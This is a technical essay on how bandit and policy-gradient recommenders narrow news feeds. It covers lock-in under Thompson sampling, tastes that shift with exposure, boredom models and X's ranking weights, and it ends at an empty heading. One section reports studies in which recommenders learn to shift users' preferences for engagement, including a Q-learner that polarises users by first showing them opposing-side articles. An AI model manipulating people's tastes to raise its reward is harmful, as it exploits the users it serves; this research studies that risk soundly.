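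Han proved more generally that when several arms tie for best under Gaussian Thompson sampling, their shares converge in distribution to a random limit. If many readers had the same tastes, a histogram of their feeds would settle into a fixed, spread-out shape rather than a spike at equal shares. In this setting, the shape for a given version of the algorithm depends only on the number of tied arms, not on the level of the rewards. An arm's count becomes predictable only if the arm is worse than the best or is the only best one. Han notes that a full account for click-or-no-click rewards is still missing.

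The contrast is easy to see in the histograms of Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*. They ran Gaussian Thompson sampling 10,000 times, with 10,000 picks in each run. When one arm had an average reward of 1 and the other 0, with a noise variance of 1, the better arm took nearly all the picks in every typical run, and the weaker arm's count clustered around 18, as Han's formula predicts. When both averages were equal, the first arm's share was spread almost evenly over the whole range from 0 to 1. A 95/5 split was about as common as a 50/50 one. (They describe Kalvit and Zeevi's uniform limit as holding for equal click rates in general, but the theorem covers only a rate of 100%.)

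Their correction, stable Thompson sampling, widens the random draws by multiplying the variance of each one by a factor $\gamma$, which grows faster than $\ln\ln T$ but more slowly than $\sqrt{\ln T}$. Like UCB's large bonus, the extra width outgrows the noise in the estimates. Halder and colleagues prove that two tied best arms then get equal shares, and they cite a 2026 proof by Yan and Zhong for any number of arms. The drawback is that weaker arms appear about $\gamma$ times as often, and $\gamma$ was close to 10 in a simulation with 10,000 rounds. The method is meant to give valid confidence intervals, but in a news feed it would also prevent luck from deciding between two equally liked types.

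### Early lock-in under policy gradient

Policy gradient methods, which adjust a score for each type after every display, can settle permanently on one type even when another is clearly better. Designers usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward before the update. Rewards above the baseline raise the probability of the displayed type, and rewards below the baseline lower it. The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, so designers normally choose it to reduce noise.

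Chung, Thomas and colleagues found in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that the baseline can still determine where a run ends. With a low baseline, almost any outcome counts as a success, so whatever the algorithm shows first becomes more likely to appear again. In their simplest test, one arm always paid 1, the other always paid 0, and the baseline was −1, so picking the arm that paid 0 still raised its probability. They used *natural policy gradient*, a variant that makes larger updates for rarely picked arms. They ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5, 14 and 22 runs settled on the worse arm as the step size increased. They also prove that such a run has a positive probability of never picking the better arm again.

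The problem can occur without a negative baseline, which is an odd choice when rewards are 0 or 1. With three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs ended on the 0.7 arm even with the baseline that minimizes noise. A noisier baseline, set between the two highest rewards, guarantees that the best arm wins. With forced exploration, natural policy gradient converges to a unique best arm for any bounded baseline, provided that every arm keeps a minimum probability that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the updates correct for the altered sampling. Showing a random type in a fixed share of rounds meets the minimum-probability condition.

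Plain softmax policy gradient makes smaller updates for rare arms. Chung and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches the better arm in the two-arm test, but this can take extremely long. Mei and colleagues report a simulation with five arms and an unfavourable start in which the algorithm stayed near a worse option for about 8 million iterations. The algorithm used the true average rewards, so bad luck during the run did not cause the delay. A reader who sees 30 stories a day would need about 730 years to reach 8 million displays.

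Their smaller example has three arms with average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the arms start with shares of 5%, 1% and 94%, the algorithm is close to the optimum after 100 iterations. When they start with 1%, 5% and 94%, it needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best arm. Each arm's score changes in proportion to its current share, so in the second case the 0.9 arm grows faster and soon dominates. The best arm then beats the average reward by only 0.1 and its share is tiny, so its score barely changes. Equal starting shares prevent this when the algorithm knows the true averages, but a feed that learns from clicks lacks that protection because a few lucky clicks can make the shares lopsided.

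Later work has strengthened the guarantees for noisy feedback. In 2023 Mei and co-workers proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the best arm if the step size is small enough, but the right step size depends on the click gap, which a platform doesn't know in advance. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (Lu, Aghaei and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to know the gap by shrinking the step size over a number of rounds fixed beforehand. Its bound on the remaining loss depends on the lowest probability the best arm had during the run, so the bound is weakest for runs that nearly dropped that arm. Lu and colleagues point out that the result does not imply convergence to the best arm in the limit, because the steps shrink to zero. The 2025 guarantee by Lin and colleagues holds for any constant step size but doesn't bound how long convergence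 takes.

These results have little bearing on a feed with a few thousand displays per user. Lu and colleagues ran their own experiments for a million steps. For comparison, they also tested the 2023 method with a step size of $\Delta^2/(40K^{3/2})$ for $K$ arms. With two types and click rates of 12% and 10%, that step size is about 3.5 millionths. Over 10,000 displays, it would move the better type's expected share from 50% to about 50.01%. A platform that wants to personalize a feed within months needs far larger steps, for which that guarantee does not hold.

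### Two readers with the same tastes

Under the click-by-click rule from the first section, each click moves a tenth of the other type's probability to the type clicked, so luck can give two readers with the same tastes different feeds. Suppose readers A and B both click on 10% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories, and both start with an even feed. A's first click happens to be on politics, which moves A's feed to 55% politics. B's first click is on sport, which moves B's feed to 45% politics. Because A now sees more politics, A's next click has a 55% chance of being on politics, although neither reader's tastes have changed.

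Nothing pulls the feeds back towards the middle. The average change under this rule is proportional to the click gap, which is zero here, and the individual moves get smaller only near 0 and 1. If $p$ is the share of politics before a click and $p'$ the share after it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p'(1-p')\big] = (1 - 0.1^2)\, p(1-p) .$$

This measure of how mixed the feed is starts at 0.25 and shrinks by an average of 1% with every click. After 300 clicks, which take about 3,000 displays or 100 days, it averages 0.012. At least 86% of readers with these tastes must then have feeds that are more than 90% one type. Half of them end up with politics and half with sport, so A and B have an even chance of ending up with opposite feeds.

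An all-politics feed is weak evidence that the reader prefers politics. Readers with no preference end up with one half the time, and the chance for readers who prefer politics can't exceed 100%, so seeing the feed can at most double the odds that the reader prefers politics rather than having no preference. For a reader who clicks on 12% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories, an approximation for small steps gives an 86% chance of ending on politics, which raises the odds by a factor of only 1.7. The other 14% of these readers get nothing but sport. An all-politics feed is much better evidence against a strong preference for sport. A reader who clicks on 20% of sport stories and 10% of politics stories would end on politics in well under 1% of cases.

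The same caution applies to Thompson sampling when two types are tied or nearly tied. Kalvit and Zeevi cite simulations of other versions of the algorithm in which the split stays random for gaps of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, or around one percentage point after 10,000 displays. It also applies to policy gradient with large steps or a low baseline, where luck can override a clear preference. Epsilon-greedy doesn't even out ties either, because it shows whichever type currently has the better record in all but the random rounds. With UCB, by contrast, a heavily one-sided feed does indicate a real difference in click rates, given enough exploration and a long record, but the difference may be small. At click rates of 12% and 10%, the better type gets about 96% of the feed after a million displays, according to the formula above.

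When readers share a context, chance picks the same type of content for all of them. If a thousand readers had no preference between politics and sport, and each click updated a single distribution shared by all of them, they would all end up with the same type. Their identical feeds could easily be mistaken for a shared preference.

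## When what the feed shows changes what the user likes

So far, we have assumed that what the feed shows doesn't change the reader's click rates. But if a month of politics stories makes a reader like politics more, a lucky early click can create the preference that the feed later seems to reflect. If the stories bore the reader instead, politics loses its lead and the feed may broaden again.

### Interest that grows with clicks

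Jiang and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, model a single user whose interest in an item is a number $x$, positive for items the user likes and negative for the rest. An item can be one article or a whole content type. In their simulation, the user clicks on a displayed item with probability

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} ,$$

so interests of −1, 0 and 1 correspond to click rates of 27%, 50% and 73%. Each display then changes the interest by a fixed amount $\delta$:

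$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \delta & \text{after a click,} \\ x_t - \delta & \text{after a display without a click.} \end{cases}$$

Interest in items that the feed doesn't show stays where it is.

For a positive $\delta$, the average change is $\delta\,(2\phi(x)-1)$, which is positive when the click rate is above 50% and negative when it is below. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a starting click rate of 73%, about 280 displays raise the rate to 95%, ignoring noise. If the rate starts at 27%, the same number of displays lowers it to 5%. If it starts at exactly 50%, it can rise or fall, depending on the first few clicks.

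Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit one cares to name. It is *strongly degenerate* if the distance also stays large from some point on. In symbols, the two definitions are

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert x_t - x_0 \rVert = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lim_{t\to\infty} \lVert x_t - x_0 \rVert = \infty ,$$

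where the distance covers all items together.

Their two theorems concern one item that the feed shows for ever. Let $F(x,y)$ be the probability that a display changes an interest of $x$ by at most $y$. The theorem on weak degeneracy requires a tipping point $x_\circ$ with

$$F(x,0) < 1 \ \text{ for } x \ge x_\circ , \qquad F(x,0) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \le x_\circ ,$$

and $F$ must be continuous at $(x,0)$ for every $x$. In words, a display always has some chance of raising an interest above the tipping point and some chance of lowering one below it, and continuity keeps these chances from fading to nothing within a bounded range.

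The proof relies on unlimited repetition. Let the tipping point be zero. While the interest is inside any given range from $-B$ to $B$, each display has a probability of at least some small $\varepsilon$ of pushing it outward by at least $\varepsilon$. A run of $n = 1 + B/\varepsilon$ such pushes takes the interest out of the range and has a probability of at least $\varepsilon^n$. The probability of staying inside through $k$ runs of $n$ displays is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon^n)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, however small $\varepsilon^n$ is. This holds for every $B$, so the interest eventually leaves every such range.

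Strong degeneracy needs two further conditions. No single display may change the interest by more than a fixed amount $c$, and the average change $\bar f(x)$ must be greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$ for all sufficiently large $x$ and less than $-\varepsilon$ for all sufficiently negative $x$. Far from the starting point, this steady outward push outweighs the noise. An interest that gets far enough out has a better than even chance of never coming back. If it does come back, it will get that far out again, so eventually it leaves and never returns.

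The difference between the two notions matters in the simulation because Jiang and colleagues draw each item's $\delta$ uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01. For about half the items $\delta$ is negative, so a click lowers interest and an ignored display raises it. They write that, by the second theorem, interest in every item goes to an extreme, but items with a negative $\delta$ don't meet the theorem's condition on the average change. Interest in these items keeps returning towards a click rate of 50%. It is still weakly degenerate, but that can mean little in practice. With $\delta = -0.01$, interest normally stays within a few tenths of zero, and reaching even 1 would take an astronomical number of displays.

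### Five recommenders and one simulated user

The simulated user starts with interests spread evenly between −1 and 1 over 100 items. The feed shows five items per step for 5,000 steps, and Jiang and colleagues average the results over 30 runs. They compare five recommenders:

- The *Optimal Oracle* knows every item's $\delta$ and shows the five items with the highest values.
- The *Oracle* knows the user's current interests and shows the five strongest.
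- Thompson sampling and UCB have to learn from clicks.
- The last recommender picks five items at random.

Interest degenerated fastest under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. Under all but random choice, both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items, the fewest this feed can show. Random choice was slowest because it displays each item about 250 times over the whole run, while the Optimal Oracle displays each of its five items 5,000 times. The random feed still changed the user's interests, so a varied feed does not guarantee stable tastes in this model.

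Jiang and colleagues also describe the Optimal Oracle as maximizing clicks in the long run. This is doubtful, because the Oracle ignores whether the user currently likes an item. Some of the items it picks start below the tipping point, and in the simulation the user's interest in such items collapses, so they then get hardly any clicks.

Better knowledge of the user's interests generally made the drift faster, but a little error also sped it up. Jiang and colleagues found this by adding random noise to the Oracle's knowledge in runs of up to 20,000 steps. Without noise, the Oracle keeps showing the items that the user happened to like at the start, even if interest in them grows slowly. A little noise occasionally puts other items on the screen, including some with a larger $\delta$. Interest in those grows faster, so they soon reach the top five and stay there. More noise spreads the displays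 over many items and slows the drift again. When tastes can change, exploration can therefore have the side effect of finding the items to which a user is most susceptible.

### A growing pool of items

A platform can keep interest in an item from running away by showing the item only a limited number of times, which requires a supply of new items. If the pool grows more slowly than the number of displays, the average number of displays per item rises without limit, so no fixed cap can hold. (Jiang and colleagues conclude that some item must then appear infinitely often. That follows for a fixed pool but not for a slowly growing one, since each new item could get a few more displays than the one before and then disappear.)

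They tested pools that started with 100 items and had $100 + 5t^{\eta}$ after $t$ steps. With $\eta = 1$, five new items arrive at every step, the same number the feed shows. With $\eta = 0.5$, only 500 arrive over all 10,000 steps.

| Recommender | Fixed pool | 500 new items in 10,000 steps | Five new items per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | degenerates | degenerates | degenerates |
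| Oracle | degenerates | degenerates | degenerates |
| Thompson sampling | degenerates | degenerates | stops |
| UCB | degenerates | stops, with a slight upward trend | stops |
| Random choice | degenerates | stops | stops |

UCB does well because it shows every new item once before repeating any. Thompson sampling explores new items less and keeps returning to items it already favours. Neither oracle explores. The Oracle soon settles on the same few items, while the Optimal Oracle switches only to new items with a higher $\delta$, to which the user is even more susceptible.

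The word "stops" describes the first 10,000 steps, not the limit. Under random choice with the slower growth, each original item appears about 130 times in that period, too few to change interest by more than 1.3. After a million steps, it would have appeared about 1,800 times, enough for interest to reach an extreme. With five new items per step, an original item appears about six times in the first 10,000 steps.

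For a news site, the remedy depends on whether an item is an article or a type of content. Few readers see the same article twice, but if reading one politics article makes the next one more appealing, the relevant item is politics as a content type, and the pool of content types does not grow.

### Ceilings, click rates and related items

Interest has no ceiling in Jiang and colleagues' model, but they show that the results carry over to a bounded scale, where degeneracy means drifting towards the ends. Click rates, for instance, approach 0% or 100%. Whether displays keep pushing interest outward near the ends matters more than whether the scale is bounded. In a simpler version without chance, each display changes interest from $x$ to $(1+k)x + b$. If $k$ lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$ even if the feed keeps showing the item. If $k$ is positive, interest diverges exponentially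 unless it starts exactly at that level.

The tipping point is a bigger difficulty for news. In the simulation, a click raises interest as much as an ignored display lowers it, so interest grows only in items that the user clicks on more than half the time. If a reader clicks on 12% of politics stories and 10% of sport stories, with $\delta = 0.01$, about 25 politics displays lower the politics rate to 10%. A feed that always shows the better-liked type would then split its displays between the two while the reader lost interest in both. For exposure to increase interest in politics at a 12% click rate, a click would have to raise interest more than seven times as much as an ignored display lowers it. The theorems allow for this, since the tipping point can lie anywhere, but whether real readers respond that way is an empirical question.

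Jiang and colleagues also treat items as independent. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that recommenders work by inferring from one item how a user will react to similar ones. In their model, user and item each have a list of features, and the match between the two lists gives a score $s$, from which the system predicts the click rate $\phi(s)$. A user likes items with positive scores somewhat more than predicted and items with negative scores somewhat less. At a middling level of user sensitivity, for example, the true rate is 85% when the system predicts 73%. The extra clicks lead the system to raise its prediction, and the user's true rate then rises again.

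This extra liking fades at high scores, because people with firm opinions change less. Kalimeris and colleagues nevertheless prove that the user and system can both remain unchanged only when every score is zero, and that this state is unstable. From any other starting point, the estimated preferences keep growing stronger, provided the items are varied enough to cover all the features.

In the simulations, the system also finds rare content. Of the 100,000 items, 1% came from a separate, "problematic" group, and the simulated users' tastes leaned toward that group. The share of such items in the feed kept growing, even when they made up only 0.1% of the pool. The system reached these items through ordinary ones with similar features.

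However, the proof depends heavily on its assumption about users, which defines their true tastes as always more extreme than the system's current prediction. Such users have no independent tastes for the system to converge on, so the result shows what happens when users respond this way, but not how common that is.

### Users who forget or get bored

Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, extended Jiang and colleagues' model in two ways, with $\delta$ always positive. One was to add random noise with an average of zero to the user's interest at each step. The noise slowed the growth but did not stop it, because upward and downward errors cancel while the reinforcement accumulates. This held for Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy, random choice and a recommender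 that knew the true interests.

*Restarts* did limit the growth. At each step, the user has a probability $q$ of losing interest, after which only a share $r$ of it remains and the rest returns to the starting level. Once the feed has settled on a fixed set of items, an interest that started out positive stays on average below

$$\bar\delta \left( \frac{1}{(1-r)\,q} - 1 \right) ,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average step, 0.005 in their simulation. If restarts wipe out the interest entirely and happen once in 100 steps, the limit is about 0.5, a click rate of 62%. If they happen once in 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, a click rate above 99%. For someone who sees 30 stories of a type each day, that is roughly the difference between losing interest every three days and once a month. So forgetting rules out infinite interest, but it has to be frequent to rule out a nearly automatic click.

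Boredom works against concentration more directly, because it grows with exposure. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each arm a satiation level $s$ that rises with each display and fades during breaks. Leaving out noise,

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}) , \qquad \text{reward} = b - \lambda s_t ,$$

where $u$ is 1 if the feed showed the arm and 0 if not, $\gamma$ is the fraction of satiation that persists to the next round, $b$ is the reward when fresh and $\lambda$ is the strength of the effect.

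Suppose the fresh click rates are 12% for politics and 10% for sport, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda$ equal to 4 percentage points. If the feed shows only politics, its click rate drops to 10%, then 9%, and levels off at 8%. Strictly alternating politics and sport gives each type time to recover, and the average click rate is 9.7%. The feed that maximizes clicks is therefore mixed, although the reader still prefers politics when both are fresh.

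Boredom does not always restore variety. Constant exposure lowers a type's click rate by at most $\lambda\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 4 percentage points here. If the gap between the types' fresh click rates is larger than that, a *greedy* rule, which always picks the type with the highest current click rate, never switches. A reader whose fresh rates are 20% for politics and 10% for the other type would see only politics, even after its rate fell to 16%. A system that plans ahead has more reason to mix, since each break also makes later politics stories more attractive. In this model, breaks increase total clicks as long as the gap is below twice the maximum drop, or 8 points. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the greedy rule stays with the leading type until the last round, while a system that plans ahead gets a higher total reward by switching once and coming back.

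They prove that when all arms are identical, the greedy rule shows them in strict rotation and no other order gives a higher reward. When tastes are fixed, Thompson sampling could show a reader who likes two types equally almost any mix of them. If repetition bores that reader, showing both types helps even a system designed only to maximize clicks. In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, Warlop, Lazaric and Mary likewise reject the usual assumption that one fixed recommendation is best, and argue that a policy that accounts for past recommendations can beat both a fixed choice and a greedy policy. In *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020) model fatigue from irrelevant content as well as boredom with similar items.

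Data from the music service Deezer show both growing interest and boredom. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) found that users' interest in new songs rises over the first few repetitions, peaks and then falls, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. According to *Ex2Vec* (2023), the probability of listening follows the same curve for new albums but only declines for classic rock, which listeners probably knew already. Neither endless reinforcement nor pure satiation fits this rise and fall. The results apply only partly to news, because people replay songs but rarely reread articles, and tiring of one song is different from tiring of a genre.

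### When a system gains by changing tastes

In these models, tastes shift as a by-product of showing people what they click on. In some systems, the shift itself could also increase clicks. zdgroff's forum question *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues in the book *Human Compatible* that the best way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable".

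Whether an algorithm has an incentive to change a reader's taste depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a reader clicks on 12% of politics stories and 5% of sport stories, and that 100 sport stories in a row would raise the sport rate to 15%. Over 1,000 displays, showing only politics gets 120 clicks, while showing 100 sport stories at 5% and then 900 at 15% gets 140. Changing the reader's taste therefore gains 20 clicks over 1,000 displays, but the same plan would lose one click over 300. An ordinary bandit algorithm optimizes only the next click, so each early sport story counts as a loss of 7 percentage points. It has no incentive to change the reader's taste, but it will still do so if exploration happens to produce the same 100 sport stories.

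*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses a simulation to compare a recommender trained to maximize immediate engagement with one trained to maximize it over the long run. The simulation places tastes on a circle. Users whose tastes fall in some regions choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. All users start outside those regions. The researchers scored each feed by the users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

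| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement, but its feed had no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less. Penalizing these shifts largely removed the problem but reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30%. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting tastes increases engagement, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how large they would be on real platforms.

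Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a more elaborate strategy. They define a system as exploiting *user tampering* if it would recommend something different were its recommendations to have no effect on preferences. They trained a Q-learning system, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, to recommend 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed, based loosely on research into polarization, that simulated users become fonder of their own side when they see articles from the other side.

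With left-leaning users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which strengthened their left-wing preference. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed could change their preferences.

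The tampering strategy earned rewards similar to those of a crude rule that picked sources at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the best one. Repeated training still led to tampering, so a system may manipulate users even when it gains little by it. The strategy also makes the feed more varied while changing the user. Judged by category entropy, the second quarter would look like a healthy mix compared with an all-left feed.

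Training a system only on immediate results does not always prevent it from changing what its users like. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems trained this way inside a second training loop. This outer loop runs several copies at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A copy scores well when its users have become easier to predict, so the outer loop can favour copies that change their users, even though no copy plans to do so.

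The test used 20 copies of a simulated news recommender. By assumption, showing an article increased interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster with the outer loop than without it. The changes were also larger with the outer loop when comparing recommenders of equal accuracy, as long as that accuracy was above 60%. Platforms that choose between algorithms by comparing engagement over several weeks may create a similar incentive, even if each algorithm optimizes only for the next click.

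In a separate test, Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learning system a choice between a higher reward now and a higher reward in the next round, and set it to optimize only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, it still chose the higher later reward 80–90% of the time. Its consecutive choices were usually the same, so its estimate of each choice's value included the benefit of the previous choice.

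### Evidence that feeds change people's tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* cites earlier studies in which displayed content affected people's behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. It adds that the extent of harmful shifts in practice "has yet to be measured". Krueger and colleagues cite a finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before. This supports the idea that exposure changes people, but it doesn't show that they want more stories like the ones they have seen.

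Kalimeris and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users whose recommendations over a week were more than 25% videos with borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and a control group of the same size kept the normal feed. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this content relative to the control group, and their overall interaction with videos rose by up to 2%.

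The result shows that the normal feed did not maximize interaction for these users. Kalimeris and colleagues interpret it as evidence that echo chambers around such content give users a bad experience. Boredom would explain the result just as well, as would a system that had overestimated from the start how much the users liked these videos. The experiment did not measure whether users' tastes had changed.

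Observational data are even harder to interpret. If the click rate on politics rises over a year, readers may have come to like politics more, the system may have become better at picking politics articles, or readers who dislike politics may have left. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West) notes that studies of real users' browsing suggest people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as other websites. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups different feeds for some weeks and then show everyone the same stories. If the groups still clicked differently, the feeds would have changed their tastes. The Facebook experiment assigned groups at random but compared them only while their feeds still differed.

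## How closely real feeds match the bandit model

In the models so far, each reader has one sampling distribution over a few content types, and the feed draws its stories from it. Most large feeds don't have one. A program collects a few thousand items, scores each by how it predicts the reader would react, and shows the highest-scoring ones. This calculation may not involve content types, so any narrowing has to come from how the program finds, scores and orders individual items.

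### Inside X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The 2023 version already ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight. When X released new code in January 2026, it said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. But the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May version used a sum of 22 weighted actions that engineers had tuned. A fuller release on 13 August included the working weights, which Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Elon Musk announced two more changes in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon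 Musk just changed X's algorithm*, so the live feed may no longer match the August code.

The process starts with retrieval, which gathers a few thousand posts. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), some come from accounts the reader follows, and a learned model finds the rest among other accounts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, adds that this model uses both the reader's recent activity and a longer-lasting profile. The model concentrates the feed because someone who reacts to a lot of sport will probably get more sport candidates even before scoring. The variety of posts from followed accounts depends on whom the reader chooses to follow. Filters also remove posts the reader has already seen, which prevents a single post from filling the feed but doesn't prevent a single type from doing so.

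A neural network then predicts about 60 reactions to each post, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k P_k ,$$

where $P_k$ is usually the predicted probability that this reader will react in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that reaction. Antipov lists these weights, among others:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
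| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose the model predicts that a reader has a 12% chance of liking a sport post, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. For a politics post, it predicts 10%, 1% and 0.2%. The sport post scores 0.105 and the politics post 0.140, so the politics post ranks higher although the reader is more likely to like the sport post. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one reader, not counts of past reactions, so some users were wrong to conclude from them that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports need a large weight because their predicted probability is, on average, less than a thousandth of a like's.

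This score is a bandit reward that includes more than clicks. The network scores each post without reference to the other candidates, which is the property that made the bandit objective linear. A sport post gets the same score whether it is the first or the tenth, so this stage concentrates the feed too. The negative weights can slow this concentration. A predicted 0.5% chance of "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.216 points, more than the politics post's whole score. However, boredom lowers scores only once the model has learned to predict it.

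After scoring, several rules change the order. One limits repeated authors: if a feed already contains $n$ posts by an author, the next one keeps a fraction

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{\,n}$$

of its score, which gives 62.5% for the second post, about 44% for the third and never less than 25%. This spreads the feed over authors but not over topics, since ten posts about one match by ten different accounts all keep their full scores. Another rule multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. This favours the reader's own choice of accounts, which may be broader or narrower than what the retrieval model finds.

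The step that can spread topics is a *determinantal point process*, or DPP, which chooses a set of posts that score well and differ from one another. In the textbook version, the value of a pair with quality scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2) .$$

If the first post is fixed, a second post with a similarity of 0.9 to it needs about 2.25 times the quality of one with a similarity of 0.2 to count as much. X's version balances variety against score with a setting that runs from 0 (variety alone) to 1 (score alone), and the August code sets it to 0.65. The step covers only about the top 150 posts, and it limits a topic only if the similarity measure reflects topics. Pinterest introduced a DPP into its home feed in 2021 and replaced it with another variety method in early 2025, according to daily.dev's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest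 Home Feed*.

This design includes little exploration. X's code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around position 15 or 16, which is less than 3% of the 35 posts displayed. This tests whether a new post is any good, rather than whether the reader likes another type of content, as exploration does in the bandit model. The post has already passed through retrieval for this reader, so a sport fan's exploratory post may well be about sport. The code also contains a form of Thompson sampling for this one position, but X leaves it off by default.

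### Why a ranked feed can stay mixed

Stories of the same type differ in click rate, and a reader who prefers politics will still click on an exceptional sport story. If every story of a type had the same click rate, ranking by score would immediately produce the bandit result, a screen filled with the type the reader likes most.

Suppose a ranker can choose from 1,000 politics stories and 1,000 sport stories, and has the reader's true click rate for each one. The rates average 12% for politics and 10% for sport, and within each type they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the feed shows the 35 stories with the highest rates, the cut-off is about 19.7%, and about 27 of the stories are politics and 8 are sport. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the cut-off falls to about 13.8%, which almost no sport story reaches, so the feed is all politics. The mix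 therefore depends on how large the gap between the two averages is relative to the spread within each type.

A more accurate ranker can therefore produce a broader feed. A ranker that predicts only from the average for each type gives every politics story 12% and fills the screen with politics. If it can also identify the best sport stories, it includes some of them, even without exploration or a rule for variety.

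The number of available stories of each type also affects what a ranked feed shows, whereas it makes no difference in the bandit model with one arm per type. With 200 politics stories, 1,800 sport stories and the original spread, the best 35 consist of about 9 politics and 26 sport stories, even though the reader prefers politics on average. Retrieval therefore has a large influence on a ranked feed. If clicks on politics lead the system to fetch more politics stories, the mix on the screen can narrow while the score of every individual story stays the same.

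### Bandit algorithms in news recommendation

The bandit that Li and colleagues tested on Yahoo! data in 2010 was much closer to the theory. It chose one article for the main position in a front-page module, from a small pool that editors selected and kept refreshing. The data came from visits in which Yahoo! had picked the article at random. The researchers ran the algorithm on this log and counted only the visits where its choice matched the article the visitor had seen, since the log contained no feedback on any other article. The 12.5% gain in clicks comes from this replay.

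Replay gives a fair estimate of the click rate, but it can't show whether a reader's feed would have narrowed, because no visitor received a series of the algorithm's own picks. The algorithm also didn't learn a reader's lasting taste for politics or sport. The basic version of LinUCB keeps a separate model for each article to predict how readers with given characteristics will respond to it, and that model has no further use once the article leaves the pool. The editors decided which types of article were on offer.

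Microsoft's news service now combines many more signals. *How MSN ranks content* lists click-through rate alongside relevance to the user, freshness, newsworthiness and the authority of the news brand, and their relative importance may change from one view of the feed to the next. A story from a type with a slightly lower click rate can therefore still appear in the feed because it is new or important. Readers can also set some preferences.

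Newer work often gives bandit algorithms the narrower job of testing items that have little data. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Thompson sampling for this and adjusts its prior, the assumption about an item's click rate before any data arrive. If the prior treats all click rates as equally plausible, an item with no data beats an established one with a 12% click rate in 88% of draws.

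Even this limited use is hard to justify to a platform. Su (2023) writes that exploration methods are difficult to deploy because companies struggle to measure their exact benefit, and that it is unclear whether the proven advantage of UCB and Thompson sampling over greedy rules carries over to industrial recommenders. The benefit is hard to measure partly because users who see exploratory items are worse off immediately, while the resulting data improve a model that serves everyone. An ordinary comparison between two groups of users can therefore detect the harm but miss most of the benefit.

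### Seven news recommenders over many rounds

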